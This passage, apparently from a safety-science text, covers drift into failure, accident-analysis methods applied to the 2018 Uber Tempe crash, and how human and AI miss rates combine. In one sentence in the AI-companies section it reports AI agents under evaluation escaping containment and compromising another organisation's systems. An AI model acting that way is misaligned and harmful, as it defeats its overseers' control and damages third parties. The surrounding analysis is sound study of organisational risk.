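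Vaughan thought that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, not that they had weighed the astronauts' lives against the schedule and chosen the schedule. Her idea also differs from practical drift because people at NASA recorded the erosion and accepted it through the proper reviews. An inspector who compared the AWACS crews' work with their written duties might have noticed the missing handovers, but at NASA the same inspector might have found the paperwork in order.

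A short calculation shows how little those safe returns could prove. Shuttles had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. Suppose each flight had the same probability *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The probability of 24 successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a run would be only 5% likely:

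(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record therefore could not rule out a risk of nearly 12% per flight. This is an upper limit, and the real risk may have been much lower. However, 24 successes would have been 79% likely at a risk of one in 100 and almost certain at one in 100,000, so managers could learn very little from the record about which of those two figures was right. NASA would have needed almost 3,000 flights without a loss to rule out a risk above one in 1,000 with the same confidence.

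A record without disasters is some evidence of safety, although Barkett and colleagues call that inference logically invalid. If each shuttle flight had carried a one-in-five risk of disaster, 24 successes in a row would have happened only about once in 200 attempts, so the record was good evidence that the risk was lower. It was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe enough to fly, and the eroded seals gave NASA more informative evidence. The calculation also assumes that every flight carried the same risk, and a launch after a freezing night may have been riskier than any of the 24.

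### When the standard itself moves

Dekker's "drift into failure" is a broader idea that includes normalisation of deviance. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features: competition for scarce resources, small steps, great sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that behaves unexpectedly in use, and the contribution of the committees and regulators who are supposed to prevent accidents. Practice can drift without departing from the standard, because the people in charge of the standard may keep changing it.

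Dekker's most detailed case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The thread had worn away on a nut that needs regular greasing, in the mechanism that angles the tailplane. *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* (Dekker, 2011) recounts that the manufacturer originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the airline changed it to eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours. Each increase after 1985 was about 60% or less, but the final interval was at least seven times the original.

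Managers could easily measure the time and money that each extension saved, but nobody had a comparable measure of how much it reduced safety. Longer intervals also made a missed greasing more serious. If mechanics miss one on a 350-hour cycle, the part goes 700 hours between greasings, but on a 2,550-hour cycle it goes 5,100.

Dekker stresses that the extensions broke no rules and that the regulator accepted them, but some of the maintenance was poor. The recovered part showed no sign that it had been adequately greased when last scheduled, and the airline had measured wear using a fixture that did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. Poor maintenance is therefore part of the explanation, and drift helps to explain why its results were so terrible.

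The design of Boeing's 737 MAX, which Barkett and colleagues also discuss, followed a similar course. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing had modified its old 737. This was quicker than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Engineers later gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing judged each change acceptable.

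Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. This fits Dekker's account better than Vaughan's. Boeing made the crucial changes before the aircraft carried passengers, so the reassurance came mainly from decades of successful cooperation with the FAA rather than from a run of safe flights with the new software.

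### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep safety information from people who could act on it, and the gradual loss of independent oversight. In September 2026 they argued that all four are present in the companies building the most advanced AI.

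AI companies set their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results, much as Boeing's employees did the FAA's work. Several former safety researchers have said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety. OpenAI has reported that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems.

Much of the rest is analogy. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted in AI development just as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, so their writers could predict such a shift but not observe it in today's companies. Barkett and colleagues also say that safety concerns "may not reach" the people who decide on releases, but they describe no release in which this happened, and nothing comparable to the Thiokol engineers'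 teleconference. Deviance is also an awkward concept here because AI companies are still working out what normal practice should be, whereas NASA had mature procedures.

They admit most of this, writing that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and revised safety policies would also be expected in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they propose that researchers code successive versions of the companies' policies and compare the changes with outside events. Revisions should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but loosen the rules in response to competitors if they are normalising deviance. The test is worth running, but the results may be hard to interpret, because a competitor's new model can bring both commercial pressure and new information about safety.

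### Organisations that drift without a disaster

Researchers chose nearly all of these cases because they ended badly. If most organisations under commercial pressure drift, and very few have disasters, then finding drift before a disaster is weak evidence that drift caused it. Barkett and colleagues say they picked their three cases for the quality of the records, which organisations that have not failed keep private. They accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they lead to failure. Dekker and colleagues also concede that studying past failures is of limited use for prediction.

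Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, which found consistent evidence of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered studies that applied the concept, so they are weak evidence of how common the process is in organisations generally.

Dekker reports evidence against a simple version of the theory. Deregulation exposed American airlines to much fiercer competition from the late 1970s, yet airline safety steadily improved in the following years. Something must have outweighed the effect of competition. Rasmussen's diagram allows for this by including a counter-pressure from safety campaigns. But unless someone measures both pressures in advance, he can attribute a crash to stronger cost pressure and a safe decade to stronger safety pressure.

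Even the word "drift" may reflect hindsight. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a post on a safety blog, objects that the word suggests a slow, aimless process which people recognise only afterwards. Snook evidently had doubts too, as he headed part of his final chapter "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" The people who extended the greasing intervals decided on each extension deliberately, but nobody chose the total increase.

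Studies of ordinary work answer part of the objection. Rasmussen cites research which found that nuclear power plant operators repeatedly modified their instructions, often for good reasons given their workload and the time available. This supports the claim that practice departs from procedure even when there is no accident to explain, but it does not show that the departures add up towards danger. Participants in a 1989 World Bank workshop thought that high-reliability organisations had learned to work both efficiently and safely close to the boundary. If so, an organisation can approach the boundary without crossing it, although the doubts about how researchers measured those organisations' safety apply here too.

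*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) calls for far more research of this kind, focused mainly on work rather than accidents, and criticises safety theorists for no longer testing their ideas against one another. A fair test of drift would begin before anyone knew which organisations would have accidents. Researchers could record maintenance intervals, wear readings or skipped handovers at many airlines, then see whether margins shrink faster where cost pressure is greater and whether accidents follow. Rasmussen also makes a falsifiable prediction that people will use up much of any extra margin designers give them, as he thinks they have done with radar and anti-lock brakes.

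Dekker does not claim that drift makes failure inevitable, and managers can use the idea even if they cannot predict a crash. Suppose an airline wants to extend the greasing interval for a part from 1,600 hours to 2,550, when the manufacturer originally recommended 350. Its managers can ask for evidence that 2,550 hours is safe, instead of asking only whether the increase from 1,600 looks reasonable.

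## Methods for analysing an accident as a system failure

Safety researchers have devised several methods for finding how interactions between the parts of a system led to an accident. The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same accident. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a useful example because anyone looking for a single faulty part has at least two good candidates: the operator, who was streaming a television show, and the software, which never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

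### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software tracked Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
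|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

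Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator got no warning during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and initiated gentle braking. The operator turned the wheel almost at the moment of impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

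A rough calculation shows how these rules combined. When the software identified the emergency, the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop. The crash therefore counted as unavoidable, so the rules prohibited hard braking. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the alert and the gentle slowdown would only have started a second earlier. Braking at the limit from the moment the software identified the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit at more than 30 mph.

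The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a moving dummy, the car either avoided it or hit it at a much lower speed.

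### The operator, the company and the state

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence without enough checking.

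Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that work. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car.

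The Board gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address operators' complacency as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

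The Board emphasised phone use in its probable cause, but in its six recommendations it mostly asked for somebody to review companies' safety plans. Two recommendations went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials, one to Uber and none to operators.

### Slices of cheese and a checklist

James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people close to the hazard, and their effects are immediate. Latent failures are earlier decisions, often by managers or designers, that can go years without causing visible harm.

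In Tempe the slices would include Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking, the operator, the second operator, the company's supervision and the state's oversight. Uber had removed two of them, Volvo's braking and the second operator, and the others had holes. The NTSB takes a similar view, describing the two that Uber removed as layers of safety redundancy.

The picture can mislead people into thinking that the slices are independent. The engineers accepted a braking delay partly because the operator was supposed to brake, and the operator presumably felt able to look away because the software had driven well. The second operator's value would also have depended on how the two affected each other's attention. If each had looked away 34% of the time, independently, nobody would have been watching for about 0.34 × 0.34, or 12%, of the trip. The actual share might have been lower, since few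 people would watch a show at work beside a colleague, or higher if each had relied on the other.

HFACS turns the model into a checklist with four levels. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied it and seven other methods to the crash, using the NTSB's short preliminary report and press coverage. Their HFACS analysis includes these entries:

- Organisational influences: Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme.
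- Unsafe supervision: Uber gave the operator too many tasks.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts: Volvo's safety system was off, the software misclassified Herzberg, and a paved area in the central reservation looked like a crossing.
- Unsafe acts: Herzberg did not use the crosswalk, and the operator allegedly watched a show.

The checklist is easy to use, but its original four levels stop at the company, so Arizona's role doesn't fit anywhere in it. It also classes Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo system as a condition of the technology, two levels below the organisation that made the decision, with nothing to connect the two.

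### AcciMap

An AcciMap, a method that Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a diagram of causes arranged by level, with government near the top and equipment and surroundings at the bottom. Rasmussen used six levels, and Stanton and colleagues added two more for national committees and international influences. They built theirs in three steps:

1. They listed everyone and everything that might have influenced the crash. This gave 19 "actors", ranging from the International Organization for Standardization to the bicycle.
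2. They wrote down what each actor did or failed to do, which produced 39 decisions, actions and events.
3. They drew arrows between these to show which influenced which, and looked for possible changes at every level.

One chain in their diagram starts in California, where Uber argued that it needed no permit to test because a person would be in the car. The state's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state, and the company set up a programme there with one operator per car on eight-hour shifts. An investigator who began with the operator's phone might never have found the dispute over permits. The chain is probably too simple, though, since the NTSB lists San Francisco among the places where Uber was testing at the time of the crash.

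The arrows show that one thing influenced another, but not how much. The governor's encouragement and the operator's phone get the same kind of box, although putting the phone away would almost certainly have made more difference that night.

The diagram also depends on the facts available when someone draws it. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no lighting, and one of their 21 recommendations was to improve it. The NTSB later found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit Herzberg's path well enough for an operator to see her. Their diagram has a box for the software's slow classification, but none for the way it discarded her earlier positions or for the deliberate one-second delay. None of their recommendations deals with either. These problems come more from the early evidence than from the method, but a diagram with 39 boxes and many arrows can make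 an analysis look more complete than it is.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or software, issues commands to whatever it controls and gets feedback about the results. It also has a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, which they can do even if nothing breaks.

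CAST, or Causal Analysis using Systems Theory, is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. The analyst first names the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it. In Tempe the hazard was a car heading for a person without braking, and the limit was that the car must slow down in time for anyone in its path. The analyst next draws the control structure, which here runs from Arizona through Uber's managers to the operator, the software and the car. The analyst then searches for unsafe control actions, which are commands that a controller gave wrongly, gave at the wrong time or failed to give. For each one, the analyst looks for the process model and the feedback that would explain it.

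| Controller | Control missing or late | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Hard braking | An object standing still or moving along the next lane | Herzberg's earlier positions |
| Operator | Taking over | Presumably, that the car could manage | Any warning before the last 0.2 seconds |
| Uber's managers | Enforcing the phone rule | Presumably, that operators were watching the road | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched |
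| Arizona | Reviewing the test plans | Presumably, that a person in the car was enough of a safeguard | Any application or safety plan from Uber |

Laying out the crash this way shows a pattern that a list of failures would hide. The software was designed to rely on the operator in an emergency, the operator relied on the software, and the managers and the state relied on both without checking either.

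The analysis also suggests that a much earlier warning might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to a warning. That response would have been too slow for a warning that came with 1.2 seconds left. A useful warning would have had to come before the software could tell that Herzberg was in danger. Stanton and colleagues concluded from their own CAST analysis that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback, but the unwatched recordings and silent delay described in the NTSB's final report make feedback look at least as important.

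The column of process models is the weak point. The software's model is on record, but three entries begin with "presumably" because nobody recorded what the people believed. The operator may have trusted the car, or she may have known the risk and wanted to watch the show. CAST leads analysts toward the first explanation but cannot show that it is right.

### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from how work is done when it goes well. The analyst lists the functions that people and machines must carry out, such as classifying objects or watching the road. Each function can have up to six aspects: its input, its output, the preconditions for starting it, the resources it uses, the time available, and whatever controls it. The output of one function is often the input or precondition of another, and these links form a network. The analyst then works out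 how each function normally varies and where several ordinary variations could combine into something dangerous. Hollnagel borrowed the word "resonance" from physics, where small vibrations can reinforce one another.

Classification in an unfinished driving system is bound to waver, usually without harm. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator's attention also varied. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, 16 of them for less than three seconds. These variations mattered because predicting Herzberg's path required a steady classification and emergency braking depended on someone watching the road. In the last six seconds, more than four seconds of unstable classification coincided with a five-second glance. Either an attentive operator or better tracking could have compensated for the other's failure.

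FRAM explains well why the same habits had been harmless on so many other trips. Its neutral vocabulary is less suitable for describing the operator's phone use. "Variation in performance" is an odd term for streaming a show for a whole trip when Uber had dismissed nine operators for breaking the same rule. A competent colleague who saw it would have objected without knowing how the trip would end. Analysts using FRAM can also slip back into searching for faults. Stanton and colleagues reported that seven of the 13 functions in their model did not behave as safe operation required, and those seven closely resemble the failures they listed using HFACS.

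### What each method would change

The methods lead most naturally to different recommendations.

| Method | Pattern in the crash | Recommendation that follows |
|---|---|---|
| HFACS | An overloaded operator breaking a rule | Reduce the operator's tasks and check for phone use |
| AcciMap | A company testing where it needed no permit | Require permits and set standards for road tests |
| CAST | Controllers relying on one another without feedback | Monitor operators' attention live and warn them sooner |
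| FRAM | Unstable tracking during a glance away | Keep an object's history when its classification changes |

A careful analyst could arrive at any of these with any of the methods, and the NTSB's report covers most of the same points without an AcciMap, control structure or FRAM model. Analysts can therefore look beyond the operator without these methods. In practice, the methods help by making analysts with less time or experience than the NTSB's staff examine parts of the system that are easy to forget.

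Uber made several of these changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and reported the lapse to a supervisor. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and rewrote the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

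This result counts against the claim by Stanton and colleagues that the whole system has to change to make such collisions rarer. If Uber's simulation is right, better software alone would have saved Herzberg, much as a piece of rubber on a lever stopped B-17 pilots from raising the wheels by mistake. The claim is more plausible for later crashes, because an unfinished driving system will have other weaknesses that its engineers have not found. It will still need someone in the car to watch the road and someone at the company to check that they are watching.

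### Eight methods compared

Stanton and colleagues wanted to find the best method for a proposed British body that would investigate road crashes. Besides HFACS, AcciMap, CAST and FRAM, they tried four others:

- Fault tree analysis works backwards from the accident through the combinations of events needed to produce it.
- Bow-tie analysis sets out the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers in between.
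- STEP plots what each person or machine did along a timeline.
- EAST looks for broken points in networks of tasks, information and people.

One study compared the methods on four sets of criteria. The first was how many of six levels, from equipment to government, each method covers. AcciMap and CAST cover all six, and bow-tie analysis only three. The second was how many of seven principles of accident causation each method can represent. AcciMap can represent six, bow-tie analysis four, FRAM three and most of the others five. The third set covered methodological qualities, including evidence of reliability and validity, and AcciMap and fault trees did best. The fourth covered practical matters such as ease of use and time. AcciMap came first again, and the study recommended it.

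This comparison relied more on opinion than on testing. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a guide for policymakers based on the same work, three human factors experts supplied the ratings of low, medium or high. Nobody gave the methods to separate groups of investigators to see which group found more. The first two sets of criteria come from Rasmussen's 1997 paper, which is also the source of AcciMap. Stanton admits it may be unsurprising that AcciMap did well on the seven principles. In his favour, EAST, which he helped invent, did not come first.

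AcciMap could not represent one principle, the migration of work from safe to unsafe, which Rasmussen's own three boundaries describe. An AcciMap is static, so it can include Uber's decision to remove the second operator but not how operators' attention changed over the following five months.

The ratings show that little was known about whether the methods work. For five of the eight, including CAST and FRAM, the experts entered "not applicable" for both reliability and validity. Fault tree analysis, the oldest of the eight and the most closely tied to the component view, was the only method they rated high on both.

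### Whether analysts agree

Two competent analysts who use the same method on the same crash should find broadly the same causes. Researchers call this inter-rater reliability. Intra-rater reliability is whether one analyst gets the same result on a second attempt. A method can be reliable and still wrong, so researchers also test validity, often by comparing an analyst's findings with a reference analysis by experts.

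Counting agreements can be misleading, because two people will agree about many factors by both leaving them out. Suppose a classification scheme has 60 possible factors and the experts' analysis includes 20 of them. An analyst also picks 20, of which *a* = 12 are on the experts' list and *b* = 8 are not. The analyst has therefore missed *c* = 8 of the experts' factors, and both have left out *d* = 32. They agree on 44 of the 60 factors, or 73%, but someone who picked 20 factors at random would agree with the experts on about 56%.

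The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guesswork:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)]

The score in this example is (12 × 32 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 20 × 40 × 40) = 320 / 800 = 0.4. The analyst missed two-fifths of the causes the experts identified and named an equal number that the experts did not.

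In *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues applied this measure to a newer systems method for predicting risks and found that the method had weak to moderate reliability and validity. They still thought the method was worth using, provided that its developers improved the procedure.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared AcciMap, CAST and the more recent AcciNet as methods for analysing past accidents, using analyses that took 180 hours in all. The study examined agreement between analysts and each analyst's consistency over time. It found no statistically significant or practically meaningful difference in consistency between the three methods. Consistency therefore gives an organisation little reason to choose one over another, but this finding does not show that any of them is consistent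 enough.

A companion study of validity, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues' *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, was also cautious, concluding that researchers still need to show that the methods work before people can use them with confidence. Several members of the team helped to develop or promote systems methods, which makes their caution somewhat more credible.

Low agreement between analysts would matter most if an organisation combined the results of many investigations. If one analyst blames training where another blames staffing, the totals will partly reflect who did the analysis. AcciMap is especially prone to this because it has no built-in list of factors. Stanton and colleagues recommend adding one, as Newnam and Goode have done for lorry crashes. However, analysts with a list may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. Disagreement does less harm in a single inquiry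 where several analysts pool their findings. One may notice what another has missed, though somebody still has to decide which findings are mistaken.

### Cost, boundaries and endless causes

Systems analyses take time. The experts in Stanton's guide gave CAST and FRAM their highest rating for time required and their lowest for ease of use. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and Stanton and colleagues accept that there are not the resources to produce an AcciMap for every death. They would reserve full investigations for crashes with several deaths and for types of crash that keep recurring. This is sensible, but it leaves out the uneventful cases needed for comparison, as does much research on drift.

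These methods also require training. Salmon, King and colleagues tested AcciMap and Net-HARMS in healthcare in *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, and concluded that practitioners need education in systems thinking, better supporting materials and easier methods. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes an alleged gap between the methods researchers favour and those practitioners use. A hospital with one part-time investigator may learn more from a simple method used well than from an unfinished control structure.

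A more basic objection, which also applied to the burnt-out light at Taipei, is that a chain of causes has no natural end. The AcciMap of the Tempe crash includes the location of a homeless shelter, because Herzberg was apparently on her way there. An analyst could then ask why she was homeless, and look into rents and drug treatment in Arizona. Each of these might be a real influence, but a report that included them all would give nobody a clear idea of what to do. The analyst also chooses which actors to include. An analyst working for the company might include no one above the operator, while one working for the operator's lawyer might include everyone up to the board of directors.

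It is fair to reply, as people usually do, that every explanation has to stop somewhere, including one that stops at the operator. Leveson's view that the boundary depends on the purpose helps the analyst choose where. If the purpose is to prevent more deaths in road tests, an analyst can keep a cause when somebody could change it and the change would plausibly prevent other crashes. Arizona's lack of a permit process passes this test because, when the NTSB adopted its report, other companies could still test there in the same way. The shelter's location mostly fails, but the paved area that tempted people to cross passes, and the city later replaced the paving with rocks.

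Uber also had recordings of its operators on uneventful journeys, so this operator's behaviour could have been compared with ordinary work. If many operators spent a third of their time looking down, the explanation would have to concern the job more than this operator. Studying those recordings for a few weeks might have been more informative than drawing a more elaborate diagram.

### Whether the methods prevent accidents

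The studies by Hulme and colleagues measured agreement between analyses, so they do not establish that organisations using AcciMap, CAST or FRAM have fewer accidents than similar organisations using older methods. The experts in Stanton's guide rated each method for evidence of practical impact. Only fault trees and bow-tie analysis received a high rating; AcciMap, CAST and FRAM were rated medium, and EAST low. These ratings are again judgements, and the older methods have had longer to build up such evidence.

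Such an effect would be hard to detect even if it were real. Suppose a police region has about 100 road deaths a year. If they occur independently, chance alone will often move the total up or down by ten. If a better method of investigation saved five lives a year, it would take data from many regions or many years to distinguish that effect from chance. Airlines and nuclear plants have so few disasters that a direct test is practically impossible.

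Researchers could measure the earlier steps instead by giving the same incidents to investigators who use different methods, then recording which recommendations organisations adopt and whether the same hazard comes back. In 2018 the British government gave the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, £480,000 to lead a trial of new approaches to investigating road crashes, with police forces in England collecting the data. Such a trial could compare methods if some forces kept their existing one.

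## Why human and AI error rates do not simply combine

Organisations often try to reduce errors by having a person check an AI system, or the reverse. On the component view, the benefit is easy to calculate. If a laboratory supervisor and an AI system each miss 10% of hazards, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hazards.

The figure is higher if their misses are correlated. If *p* is the miss rate of each and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a hazard is

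*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the supervisor and the AI each miss 10% of hazards, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the share of hazards that both miss is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, or 3.7%. This is nearly four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

Misses can be correlated even if the supervisor and the AI never influence each other, because some hazards are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose one hazard in ten is hard, and the supervisor and the AI each miss 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the share of all hazards that both miss is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%.

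An analyst can add a correlation to the calculation, much as THERP does for two people. It is harder to account for the person and the AI changing each other's behavior, because then neither has a fixed miss rate to put into the formula.

### The case for combining different kinds of error

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system with mediocre scores can still make a laboratory much safer. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards on LabSafety Bench, a laboratory safety test for AI models, and its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour replies that the important figure is how many hazards the person and the AI both miss. People get tired, overlook things while concentrating on something else, and become used to risks. Language models make mistakes for other reasons, so they may catch hazards that people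 miss.

Radpour illustrates this by multiplying miss rates. The last column below repeats the calculation with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3. For unequal miss rates *p* and *q*, the probability that both miss is *pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

| Person alone misses | AI alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 13.9% |
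| 20% | 30% | 6% | 11.5% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 30% | 15% | 21.9% |

The benefit shrinks, but the pair still does better than the person alone in every row, so Radpour's conclusion doesn't depend on complete independence. If the person still misses 20% and acts on every correct warning, adding the AI cannot increase the number of missed hazards, however high the correlation. The argument is more vulnerable on those two conditions than on independence. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to wrong output, but maintains, without offering measurements, that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits.

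Some evidence suggests that people and AI miss different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those people missed. But the study included only cases on which the AI and the readers disagreed, so it could not measure how often both miss the same cancer.

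*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms (breast X-rays) from 220 women. They could see the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer 52 times and the second reader missed it 45 times. If these misses had been independent, they would have coincided about six times. They coincided 32 times, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. This figure is only a rough guide because it pools human and AI first readers and counts the same difficult cancers several times. It also doesn't separate the difficulty of the cancers from the influence of the first reader's marks.

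The share of cancers caught differed according to who read first. Working alone, the AI caught 83.6% and the radiologists averaged 84.3%, so a calculation from their separate rates predicts almost the same result for either order. After the second reading, the share was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The difference is roughly ten readings and could be chance, but it shows why researchers need to measure the pair's performance directly.

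### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skills they need to take over if they don't use them. Better automation makes both problems worse, because the person has less to do and gets only the most difficult cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

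In breast screening, the cancers an AI misses can be rare. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist sees one case in about 170 women. If an AI catches 85% of the cancers, the ones it misses occur in only about one woman in 1,100. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week. Even at that rate, a radiologist whose main job is to catch the AI's misses might go for days without finding one.

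Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a reading test using 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists caught 81% of these cancers in the test, compared with 61% in ordinary screening. They also gave many more false alarms, clearing only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% in ordinary screening. They seem to have become more willing to call an image suspicious rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The stakes were also different, because no patient was waiting for the test result.

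With help from an AI, the radiologists in the test caught 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. The researchers had set up the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it probably made the radiologists more reluctant to flag a possible cancer. In a hospital, that might be an improvement or a danger, depending on how many false alarms there were already.

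### Wrong advice and false reassurance

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical experiments on automation bias. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it does not measure how much harm this does in practice, because real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one.

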